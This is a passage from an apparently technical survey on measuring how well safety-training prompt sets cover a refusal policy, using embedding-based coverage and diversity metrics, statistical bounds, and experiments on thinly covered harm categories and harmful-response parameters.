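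The choice of τ matters far more. The table gives POLARIS's coverage for five collections of harmful requests, measured with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2.

| Benchmark | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| HarmBench | 45.15% | 73.91% | 93.21% |
| SORRY-Bench | 39.57% | 73.17% | 93.13% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 29.24% | 68.38% | 94.80% |
| SOS-Bench | 8.90% | 54.20% | 94.87% |

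POLARIS's coverage of SOS-Bench is poor at a threshold τ of 0.4 and excellent at 0.6. It covers HarmBench five times as well as SOS-Bench at 0.4, but slightly less well at 0.6. Lu and colleagues report all three thresholds, though their claim of comprehensive coverage is based on the result at 0.6. A single coverage percentage therefore means very little. Developers could show people a few hundred pairs of prompts, ask whether each pair describes the same situation, and choose the τ that best reproduces the answers. They would need to repeat this for every embedding model, because the same distance can mean different things in different models.

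The score detects gaps that clause counts miss. POLARIS had at least one query for every clause of every policy source, but it covered less than a tenth of SOS-Bench at 0.4. SOS-Bench's requests involve chemistry, pharmacy, medicine and other sciences. When Lu and colleagues steered the generator towards those sciences without adding any clauses, coverage rose to 17.11 percent at 0.4 and 68.90 percent at 0.5. A developer could use the measure to decide which training prompts to write next.

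A low score is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced their 8-billion-parameter generator with a 20-billion-parameter one, coverage of SOS-Bench at 0.6 fell from 94.87 to 75.19 percent and novelty rose from 62.88 to 72.31 percent. They attribute this to the larger model writing more creative queries. Queries that had drifted from the policy could also produce the same changes, so someone has to read the queries to find out which explanation is right.

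### Coverage by cluster

Clustering also needs a reference set, but it uses groups instead of a threshold. The developers embed the reference prompts, group nearby ones with an algorithm, and calculate the share of clusters that contain at least one training prompt. Each cluster counts once, no matter how many near-duplicates it contains.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *From Macro to Micro*. A tool called BERTopic embeds the texts, may reduce the number of dimensions, and groups the results with a density-based algorithm such as HDBSCAN. They used the clusters to control the diversity of training sets drawn from 117,000 prompts. At fixed sizes of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 prompts, they varied the number of clusters the prompts came from and sampled evenly across them.

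To measure coverage, a developer has to assign the training prompts to clusters built from the reference prompts. If each prompt were assigned to its nearest cluster regardless of distance, a prompt about car insurance would count towards some pharmacy cluster. The assignment therefore needs a maximum distance, which is again a version of τ.

Measured coverage also depends on the chosen number of clusters. The pharmacy's 100 prompts might well reach all of ten broad clusters, but they could reach at most half of 200 narrow ones. HDBSCAN sets the number from the data, but leaves isolated points outside every cluster, so the rarest requests drop out of the calculation. POLARIS's weights instead make such requests count for more. Since a rare request may be the one that matters for a safety policy, it makes sense to list the unclustered prompts separately.

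An advantage of clusters is that the developer can read them. A cluster of 30 questions about medicines in pregnancy that contains no training prompts is much easier to act on than a coverage score of 82 percent.

### Diversity without a reference set

Diversity measures use only the training prompts. The most common one is the mean pairwise distance,

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

which averages the distance over all pairs. It responds weakly to variety once a set contains a few distinct groups. Suppose 100 prompts form two groups of 50, with identical prompts inside each group and a distance of 1 between the groups. The mean is 0.51. With four groups of 25 it rises to 0.76, and with 100 completely different prompts it reaches 1. The step from four distinct questions to 100 therefore adds only about a third.

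Friedman and Dieng proposed an alternative in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts with an n-by-n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of prompts, such as one minus their cosine distance, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n are non-negative for a suitable similarity function and add up to one, so they can take the place of shares in the entropy formula:

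Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The result is an effective number of distinct prompts. It equals 1 if all prompts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4. The three sets above would have Vendi scores of 2, 4 and 100.

The Vendi score extends the effective number of clauses, since both are the exponential of an entropy, a definition of diversity from ecology. If all pharmacy prompts for the same clause were identical and prompts for different clauses had a similarity of zero, the non-zero eigenvalues would be the clause shares (0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05), and the score would be 2.8 as before. With real embeddings, the score also reflects variety within clauses and can be computed without labels.

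*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, with lower orders giving more weight to rare kinds of prompts. The simplified pharmacy set would score 3.3 at order 0.5 and 2.3 at order 2. A developer worried about thinly covered clauses would prefer a low order.

None of these scores can show that a subject is missing, because they are calculated without reference to what the policy governs. The pharmacy could raise its Vendi score by adding twenty prompts about football. Diversity scores are more useful for finding repetition within a clause. If the 60 dosing prompts had a Vendi score of 3, the developers would know that they had written a few questions many times.

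### Testing the diversity measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 of these measures. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and changed one property along each sequence. For variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. For balance, they went from equal shares to one category holding half the items. For disparity, which is how different the categories are from one another, they spread 50 categories over 10 to 50 broader domains. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ordering.

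One version of the test used artificial points, and six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three properties. The other version used Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as the categories, and no measure reached that standard. Mean pairwise distance did well on the artificial points, but its average correlation roughly halved on real text. Su and colleagues advise against using it. Four other measures held up better on the Wikipedia sentences:

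| Measure | What it computes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each item's distances to the others are spread, summed over items | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Total squared distance from items to the centres of their clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct items | 0.77 |

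Graph Entropy divides each distance from prompt i by the sum of that prompt's distances, fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ, and then sums −fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ over all i and j. Su and colleagues recommend it when no single property is the focus, with the Vendi score as second choice. For variety, they prefer Chamfer Distance or the total length of a minimum spanning tree (the shortest network that connects all the points). For disparity, they prefer the spanning tree, though they consider even this measure weak.

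Graph Entropy and the length of the spanning tree both grow with the number of prompts, so developers should compare samples of equal size. Chamfer Distance can mislead when the set contains duplicates. If every prompt appears twice, each one has a neighbour at distance zero and Chamfer Distance drops to zero, while the Vendi score doesn't change.

The embedding model affected these results too. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with the main model but 0.50 with a larger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. As expected, the measures could not capture differences in topic when computed with an embedding model designed to represent writing style.

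About 18 percent of the Wikipedia sentences that one author checked had no clear connection to their assigned topic, which may explain part of the drop from artificial points to real text. The researchers also left out ten measures, including NovelSum, which was designed for instruction-tuning data. For safety prompts, the larger concern is that Wikipedia topics such as tea culture and prisons are much further apart than two clauses about medicines. A measure that ranks collections of Wikipedia sentences poorly may do worse when the important difference is whether a dose is above or below the maximum.

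### Telling training prompts from test prompts

If the developers have a set of test prompts, they can also measure how different it is from the training set as a whole with the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). They take equal numbers of prompts from the two sets, label them 0 and 1, mix them and split them into two parts. They train a classifier on the first part and use it to predict which set each prompt in the second part came from. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50 percent. Clearly higher accuracy means that the sets differ.

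Many applications report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. Here, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't separate the sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this test to safety data, comparing training prompts with three public benchmarks. It fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the embeddings and averages the AUC over five splits of the data. It also compares two halves of the training data with each other to show what AUC to expect when there is no real difference.

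Small prompt sets make the test weak. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives two reasons for this. Part of the sample has to go to training the classifier, and accuracy can take only a limited number of values. If the pharmacy compared its 100 training prompts with 100 test prompts and held out 40 of the 200, the classifier would have to get 26 right, or 65 percent, for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Rotating the held-out part, as in the five-split version, makes better use of the data.

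A high AUC shows that the sets differ, but the cause could be trivial, such as every test prompt starting with "Hello". According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, the classifier also indicates where the two distributions differ. Developers can therefore read the test prompts it identifies most confidently and judge whether the difference matters for the policy.

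A low AUC can be more misleading. Suppose 5 percent of the test prompts ask for another customer's data, a subject absent from training, and the other 95 percent have the same distribution as the training prompts. A perfect classifier would always identify the 5 percent and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, barely above chance even though an entire clause has no training prompts. The test is also symmetrical, so training prompts on subjects absent from the test set raise the AUC without leaving anything uncovered. Because the AUC measures the overall difference between the sets, developers need nearest-neighbour or cluster coverage to find a small gap.

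### Close prompts that need opposite responses

A prompt the policy permits can be very close to one it forbids, which makes distance a weaker measure for safety policies than for most other uses. In the table of pharmacy prompts, the two ibuprofen questions form a boundary pair, but an embedding model would probably place them close together because they share most of their words. If the training set contains only the forbidden question, nearest-neighbour coverage would still count the permitted one as covered.

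A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. With τ = 0.12, the forbidden question would no longer cover the permitted one, but the question about the six-year-old would no longer match the adult dosing prompt, although the policy requires the same refusal for both. The Polish question is even further away, although the policy treats it the same as the English one.

Developers can fix the calculation by counting a reference prompt as covered only if a training prompt within τ tests the same clause and requires the same kind of response. In the pharmacy's table, this cuts coverage at τ = 0.6 from 80 to 40 percent, because the permitted ibuprofen question and the question about the neighbour no longer count. However, both sets then need clause and response labels, which removes the main practical advantage of distance measures.

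With those labels, developers can also check whether an embedding model represents the boundary. They train a classifier to predict, from the embeddings of prompts for one clause, whether the policy requires a refusal or an answer, and test it on prompts about medicines that were not in its training data. If it does no better than chance with a reasonable number of examples, distances in that embedding space are a poor guide to coverage near the boundary, and the developers should count the prompts on each side by hand.

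## What statistical theory lets a coverage figure promise

A developer might hope to use a coverage figure to guarantee, for example, that a model whose training set covers 90 percent of the reference prompts will violate the policy on fewer than 15 percent of new prompts. Researchers have proved guarantees of roughly this form for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a few classes. To apply them here, a developer can treat the required kind of response, refusing or answering, as the class and a policy violation as an error. However, the guarantees depend on assumptions that safety training often doesn't meet.

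### The covering argument

A model that responds correctly to a training prompt should also respond correctly to prompts very close to it, provided that neither the policy's requirements nor the model's behaviour changes much between nearby prompts. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, expressed this idea as an inequality. They wanted to choose a few images from a large pool for people to label, so that a model trained on those images would do about as well on the whole pool as on the images it was trained on.

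Let δ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any item in the pool to its nearest training item. For a safety policy, the pool would consist of the training prompts and the reference prompts together, and δ would be the smallest threshold τ at which nearest-neighbour coverage reaches 100 percent. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|R_pool − R_train| ≤ δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n)

R_pool and R_train are the average losses on the pool and on the training items, where the loss is 0 for a perfect response and at most L. C is the number of classes and n is the size of the pool. λ₁ limits how fast the model's loss can change with distance, and λ₂ does the same for the probability that a given class is correct. The last term accounts for randomness in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

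The proof compares each pool item with its nearest training item, where the loss is zero by assumption. If the two are a distance d apart, the expected loss at the pool item can be higher by up to λ₁d because the model behaves differently there, and by up to λ₂LCd because the correct class may have changed. No distance exceeds the radius δ, so averaging over the pool gives the inequality. The number of training items doesn't appear in it, and an extra prompt improves the bound only if it reduces δ, so fifty rewordings of one dosing question would not improve it.

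Safety training meets few of the assumptions. Sener and Savarese admit that assuming zero loss on the training items isn't entirely realistic, and it is even less so for a language model that can give several answers to the same prompt. Their proof that the loss changes slowly covers only a type of image classifier. The o3 model's opposite responses to the two pyrotechnics requests suggest that a language model's behaviour can change abruptly even where the required response stays the same. The pool also has to be a random sample of the requests that matter, and a reference set written by another model isn't a random sample.

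### Why the bound fails at a refusal boundary

The assumption about λ₂ causes the most trouble. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) treats the refusal boundary as a set of prompt pairs in which the required response flips between the two prompts. The pharmacy's two ibuprofen questions were 0.15 apart in the invented table of distances. The probability that refusing is correct changes from 1 to 0 over that distance, so λ₂ must be at least 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The covering radius in the same table is 0.75, the distance from the Polish question to its nearest training prompt. With L = 1 and two classes, the bound on the violation rate is at least 0.75 × 6.7 × 2, or about 10, which rules nothing out because a violation rate can't exceed 1.

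A good model makes the bound even looser. To refuse one ibuprofen question and answer the other, the model has to switch its response over the same distance of 0.15, which raises λ₁ to at least 6.7 and the bound to 15. A model that refuses every question about doses could have a much smaller λ₁, and so a tighter bound, even though it over-refuses.

Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, worked out how small the radius δ must be for the inequality to be informative. When every item has one correct class, δ must be below Δ/C, where Δ is the smallest distance between two pool items of different classes. For the pharmacy, Δ/C is at most 0.075, and none of its five reference prompts is that close to a training prompt. Equilbey also derives a version without the factor C, which only requires δ to be below Δ. But whenever δ is below Δ, copying the class of the nearest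 training item already gives the right class for every item in the pool.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Equilbey used the usual method of reducing the radius and had to label 54 percent of one pool of images and 90 percent of another, compared by their pixels, before δ fell below Δ. The radius was also a poor guide for choosing between selections. A smaller radius tended to go with a larger gap between pool loss and training loss on the second pool, but with a smaller gap on the first once the selections were large enough. Choosing images to reduce the average distance instead of the largest one gave better accuracy than random selection on both pools. The models were small and the images simple, but these results give some reason to prefer the average distance if a developer wants to track a single number.

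Equilbey's most useful inequality for a refusal policy separates the boundary from everything else:

|R_pool − R_train| ≤ λ₁r + Lq

Here q is the share of pool items whose nearest training item has a different class. The quantity r is the sum of the distances for the remaining items, divided by the size of the pool, and R_train now weights each training item by the number of pool items nearest to it. Among the pharmacy's five reference prompts, only the permitted ibuprofen question has a nearest training prompt that requires the opposite response, so q is 0.20 and r is 0.37. If λ₁ were 1, the gap could be at most 57 percentage points. The proof needs λ₁ only for pairs that require the same response, so the boundary between the two responses no longer inflates it. The question about the neighbour's prescriptions counts as favourable because its nearest training prompt, on forgery, also calls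 for a refusal. But λ₁ depends on whether the model carries the refusal over from one clause to the other, and nobody knows its value in advance.

### A guarantee for a simpler model

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, proved a result that fits the developer's original hope more closely. It concerns the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of its nearest training example:

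error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Coverage here means nearest-neighbour coverage at a threshold τ. Purity is the share of inputs that have no input of a different class within τ. An input outside the covered region may be misclassified, but one inside it can be misclassified only if its nearest training example has a different class, in which case the input isn't pure.

A larger threshold τ raises coverage but lowers purity, so Yehuda and colleagues choose the largest threshold at which purity stays above 95 percent. With 90 percent coverage at that threshold, the error can be at most 10 + 5 = 15 percent. Developers could set τ the same way, but they would need to know the required response for each reference prompt. Yehuda and colleagues estimated purity without labels by grouping images into clusters and treating the clusters as classes. Clusters of safety prompts would probably follow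 topics, so both ibuprofen questions would land in the same cluster and the purity estimate would be too high.

The 15 percent guarantee applies to a rule that copies the nearest training response, not to a language model trained on the same prompts. It also applies only to prompts from the distribution used to calculate the coverage and purity figures.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dealt with test data from a different source. Let S be the distribution of training prompts, T the distribution of test prompts and H the class of models that training could produce. For every model h in H,

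ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error on new prompts from the training source, which developers can estimate with held-out prompts. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between S and T in how often any two models in H disagree, so half of d lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on S and T that any single model in H can achieve. If no model in H does well on both sources, λ is large, and low error on the training source guarantees little about error on T.

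The proof compares h with that best joint model. On the test source, h can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the test source than on the training source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these quantities gives the three terms.

Nobody can check every pair of models, but Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler divergence can be calculated from the accuracy measured in the classifier two-sample test. Half of this simpler divergence equals 2A − 1, where A is the best accuracy that a classifier in H can reach on equal numbers of prompts from each set. Half the divergence is therefore 0.30 at 65 percent accuracy and 0.90 at 95 percent. The divergence in the bound is at least as large as the simpler one if H includes a model that answers every prompt.

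Suppose 5 percent of the pharmacy's test prompts ask for another customer's data and the rest match the training distribution. Half the divergence is then at most 0.05, so the overall test error can be at most five percentage points higher than the error on the training source, plus λ. This is a useful limit on overall error, but it holds even if the model reveals the data every time. If instead all training prompts are in English and all test prompts are in Polish, half the divergence is 1, because two possible models can both answer every English prompt while one answers every Polish prompt and the other refuses them all. The bound then allows any error rate, although the trained model may handle Polish well.

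The second case also shows why the bound can't reliably rank prompt sets. Every all-English set gets the same useless bound, whether it covers one clause or all five. If all the test prompts share a greeting, a developer can improve the bound by adding that greeting to the training prompts, though the greeting teaches the model nothing about the policy.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term,

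4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/γ)) / m)

where m is the number of prompts from each source and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the models in H can fit. With 100 prompts from each source, 95 percent confidence and a VC dimension of only 1, this term is already 1.5. A language model's VC dimension is presumably enormous. The theory also assumes two classes, so a policy that distinguishes full answers, limited answers and refusals would need an extension.

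*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested the theory on more than 12,000 image classifiers. The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, while λ was generally small. Many classifiers did well on the test source even though it was easy to tell apart from the training source. The best measure based on the bounds had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with test error when it included λ, but calculating λ requires labels from the test source. Without λ, the correlation fell to 0.15. Error on held-out data from the training source, used alone, had a correlation of 0.71. Each correlation compares models trained on the same data with different settings, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well the bound would rank different training sets.

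### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers may also want to know how often users will raise situations that the prompt set lacks. Biologists face a similar problem when they sample animals and wonder how many species they have missed. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives a solution and credits its central formula to Alan Turing. If n₁ species appear exactly once in a random sample of N animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N.

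A type of prompt with probability p appears exactly once in N prompts with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so the expected value of n₁/N is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1) over all types. The expected chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen type is the sum of p(1 − p)^N. Matching terms in the two sums differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare types.

Suppose that 12 of the pharmacy's 100 prompts are each the only one of their situation type, such as a single question about a missed dose. About 12 percent of further prompts from the same source will then be of unseen types. A guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates from earlier work puts the true share within

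1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − γ. For 100 prompts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 52 percentage points, so the true share could be anything up to 64 percent. For 10,000 prompts, it is about five points. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, and the usual error is smaller. Good treats the variance of n₁ as roughly equal to n₁, which means that a count of 12 would typically vary by three or four between samples.

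The more serious problem is that the estimate assumes random sampling, whereas developers write prompts for particular clauses, generate them to fill quotas and delete near-duplicates. If they keep one prompt for each situation, every type appears once and the estimate is 100 percent, but if they write at least two for each, it is zero. Neither figure depends on what customers will ask. The estimate makes sense only for a random sample of real requests before any filtering, and only for further requests from the same source. It doesn't apply to customers in a new country or to attackers.

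Even with random sampling, the estimate depends on how developers define the types. If each clause is a type, no type appears exactly once in the pharmacy's prompts, so the estimated share of prompts on unseen clauses is zero. Yet if 2 percent of customers' requests concerned other people's data, a random sample of 100 would still have a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Like clause weights based on use, the estimate also doesn't account for how much harm a violation would cause.

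One prompt of a given type may not be enough to train on, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Under Good's formulas, types that appeared exactly once account for about 2n₂/N of future prompts, where n₂ is the number of types that appeared twice. If nine of the pharmacy's types appeared twice, about 12 percent of further prompts would be of types not in the sample and 18 percent of types that appeared once, so about 30 percent would be of types with fewer than two examples. This corresponds to clause coverage with a minimum of two, but weighted by use.

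*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen. Its bound remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop, but it still assumes that they draw their cases independently from a single distribution.

### What the model learned before safety training

Yehuda and colleagues analysed the nearest-neighbour classifier because it depends only on distances to the training examples and has no other inductive bias, or tendency to favour some ways of generalising over others. A language model has strong inductive biases from pretraining on very large amounts of text. Training it to refuse help with forgery may teach it a general principle about protecting people, which it then applies to customer data even if no training prompt covers that clause. Or it may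 fall back on habits from pretraining, as Anthropic has hypothesised, and respond as if the safety training had never happened.

The domain-adaptation bound holds for every model in the class, so two models with the same error on the training source get the same bound even if only one generalises to clause 5. In the covering bound, the difference could appear in λ₁, but developers would have to test the trained models to find it. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't involve the model. If the pharmacy trained two different pretrained models on its 100 prompts, one might protect the neighbour's prescription history and the other might read it out, even though both would have the same coverage figures.

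## Training experiments on missing and thinly covered topics

Researchers have to train and test models to find out how they handle topics with few or no training prompts. They can compare topics with large and small shares of one training set, or remove a topic and train again. Removal takes more compute but gives clearer evidence, because topics within one training set differ in many ways besides their share of the prompts.

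### Thin categories in one training set

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives detailed figures on thin coverage from an experiment that trained three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The experiment used versions whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, so that safe behaviour had to come almost entirely from the new training. Before the new training, these versions gave harmful responses to between 73 and 94 percent of the test prompts.

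Each training item was a prompt with one safe and one unsafe response. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. The researchers started with 92,840 response pairs from two public collections and kept 10,931. To be kept, a pair needed a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to agree that the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. The models never trained on the policy's text. The judge model also assigned every training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories, taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, or to a residual category.

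The test prompts came from three public benchmarks: AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The table shows the results for all three models together. The last column gives results for a different training method that used the same data.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, standard training | Harmful responses, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
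| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
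| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seven categories each make up less than 5 percent of the training prompts. Together they account for 14 percent of the training prompts but 39 percent of the test prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7 percent of test prompts in these categories and 16.5 percent in the others.

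The researchers don't report a rank correlation between training share and harmful rate, but the figures in their table give −0.20 across all twelve categories, so rarer categories tended only slightly towards higher rates. Two rows weaken the relationship. The residual category has the highest harmful rate despite a fairly large share of training, and child sexual abuse has the smallest share but no harmful responses. Without these two rows, the correlation is −0.78. Dropping only the residual category gives −0.34, and dropping only child sexual abuse gives −0.56.

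The residual category can arguably be dropped because it isn't a topic. Leaving out child sexual abuse, which is a topic, removes the best counterexample to the correlation, since the models had no recorded failures on it after fewer than 100 training examples. The correlation of −0.78 comes from ten rows selected after seeing the results, so developers shouldn't expect one that strong in their own data.

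Categories with more training prompts didn't always have lower harmful rates. Illegal activity made up 26 percent of the prompts and adult sexual content only 2 percent, yet illegal activity had the higher harmful rate. Because illegal activity is such a broad category, some of its clauses may still have been thinly covered.

The categories may also have differed before training. The published table doesn't give the untrained models' harmful rates by category, so it can't show how much training improved each one. Political campaigning and professional advice have some of the highest rates, and requests on these subjects are often close to ones a policy would permit. The judge's safety verdicts agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time, but the researchers report no similar check of its category labels.

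The training and test prompts differed in more than topic. The classifier two-sample test, which measures how easily a classifier can tell two sets apart, gave an AUC of 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. The harmful rates in the table could therefore partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

The benchmark with the highest AUC didn't have the most violations, either. AdvBench was the easiest to tell apart from the training data, but its average harmful rate after standard training was 21 percent, compared with 22 percent for HEx-PHI and 27 percent for SORRY-Bench. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

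### Different results from the same prompts

Changing the training method cut the harmful rate for malware and cyberattacks from 24.2 to 3.8 percent without any new prompts. The method, called Staged-Competence, puts the training pairs in order of difficulty. The untrained model first answers each prompt. An embedding model then compares this answer with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair:

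m = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

A high m means the model already answers much like the safe response, so the pair counts as easy. The researchers sort the pairs from easy to difficult and divide them into three stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a decreasing rate, so the easier half is available after a quarter of the stage. DPO limits how far a model can move from a fixed reference model, but Staged-Competence replaces that reference with the newly trained model after each stage. The models trained for the same number of steps as in standard training, except Yi, which trained for fewer.

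The harmful rate fell from 29.7 to 7.5 percent in the thin categories and from 16.5 to 4.4 percent in the others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* emphasises that the thin categories improved by more percentage points, but the rate fell by about three quarters in both groups. The thin categories' rate went from 1.8 to 1.7 times that of the others. Without the same two rows as before, the rank correlation with training share is −0.86, slightly stronger than under standard training.

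The new method therefore greatly reduced violations but left the thinly covered categories at roughly the same relative disadvantage. A developer might use category shares to guess which topics will be weakest, but predicting the violation rate itself also requires information about the training method. The models didn't achieve the lower rates by refusing everything, since over-refusal was at most 1.1 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

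The starting model also mattered. When the researchers applied standard DPO to the original releases of the same models, which still had their built-in safety training, the average harmful rate was about 2 percent for each, compared with 22, 38 and 10 percent for the versions without built-in refusals. The original developers' safety prompts probably explain most of this difference, but no coverage figure for the new training set includes them.

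Another test reduced the number of prompts while keeping the mix about the same. The researchers trained with Staged-Competence on a random half of the pairs from each difficulty stage. LLaMA's average harmful rate was 12 percent with half the data and 11 percent with all of it, while Qwen's was 46 percent with half and 4 percent with all. A balance score would have been almost the same for the half and full sets. Each figure comes from one training run, but the size of Qwen's gap suggests that developers should check the number of prompts per clause as well as each clause's share of the set.

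More data didn't always help. The researchers also trained on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in the main set. After standard training, the average harmful rate was 72 percent for LLaMA and 59 percent for Qwen, compared with 24 and 33 percent after training on the main set. The researchers suspect that the larger set's safe and unsafe labels were less reliable. The larger set also had only 4,617 distinct prompts, which it repeated with different responses. Coverage measures that count distinct prompts could detect this repetition, but they would miss the unreliable labels because they don't use the responses.

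### Parameters that harm types share

A model may not need many prompts on a topic if it handles different kinds of harm with some of the same parameters. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such parameters by removing small numbers of them. They first collected harmful responses from versions of each model that no longer refused. For each parameter W, they then calculated

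I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful response. A negative I means that setting W to zero should make the harmful response less likely. The researchers selected the parameters that most strongly supported harmful responses, excluded any that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's parameters sharply reduced harmful responses, even under attacks designed to get around refusals. That is 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion. The models largely kept their ordinary abilities but became worse at following instructions.

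The researchers tested whether harm types share these parameters by selecting them using one type and testing the model on another. The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The researchers removed prompts that fit both the selection and test categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Selecting parameters using malware prompts also reduced harmful responses on hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and almost all other pairs of categories gave similar results. The parameters selected for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, but the parameters for harmful responses hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

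These findings make it plausible that training on forgery and dosing could also reduce the disclosure of customer data. They don't show that it would, because the shared parameters help the model write harmful responses, whereas safety training usually teaches it to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities depend on largely separate parameters, and that a model that lost the ability to write harmful responses could still detect harm, explain it and refuse harmful requests.

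The tested models had also had safety training before the experiment, probably on all five kinds of harm. In OLMo-3-7B, which has published checkpoints from several stages of training, the researchers could impair harmful responses separately from refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. Training on many harm types together may have concentrated them in shared parameters. If so, the overlap wouldn't show what happens when one type is missing from the start.

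Shared parameters can also affect how a model responds to requests that a policy permits. After the removal, the models refused more harmless questions about financial advice. For the pharmacy, transfer from one clause to another could make the model disclose other customers' data less often but also refuse customers who ask about their own. The experiment used harm categories rather than a written policy, so it didn't test distinctions this fine.

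### Leaving a section out of training

A leave-one-section-out design can directly measure how much a model's compliance with a clause depends on that clause's prompts. The pharmacy's developers would train one model on prompts for all five clauses, then five more models, each without the prompts for one clause. They would test each of these five on held-out probes for its missing clause, and compare the results with those of the fully trained model and the starting model on the same probes. Clause 5 has no prompts, so the developers would need to add some before they could test the effect of removing them.

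Let v₀ be the starting model's violation rate on the probes for clause j, v_full the rate after training on all clauses, and v₋ⱼ the rate after training without clause j. If full training reduces the violation rate, then

T = (v₀ − v₋ⱼ) / (v₀ − v_full)

is the share of the improvement that occurs without the clause's own prompts. With invented rates of 80 percent at the start, 5 percent after full training and 20 percent without the clause, T is 60/75, or 80 percent. A T near zero would mean that the clause depends almost entirely on its own prompts.

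The developers should replace the removed prompts with extra prompts for other clauses, so that a difference in prompt set size can't explain the result. They also need to repeat each training run. In the DPO experiment, Qwen's harmful rate on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three runs with the same method. Training each of the six pharmacy models three times would take 18 runs.

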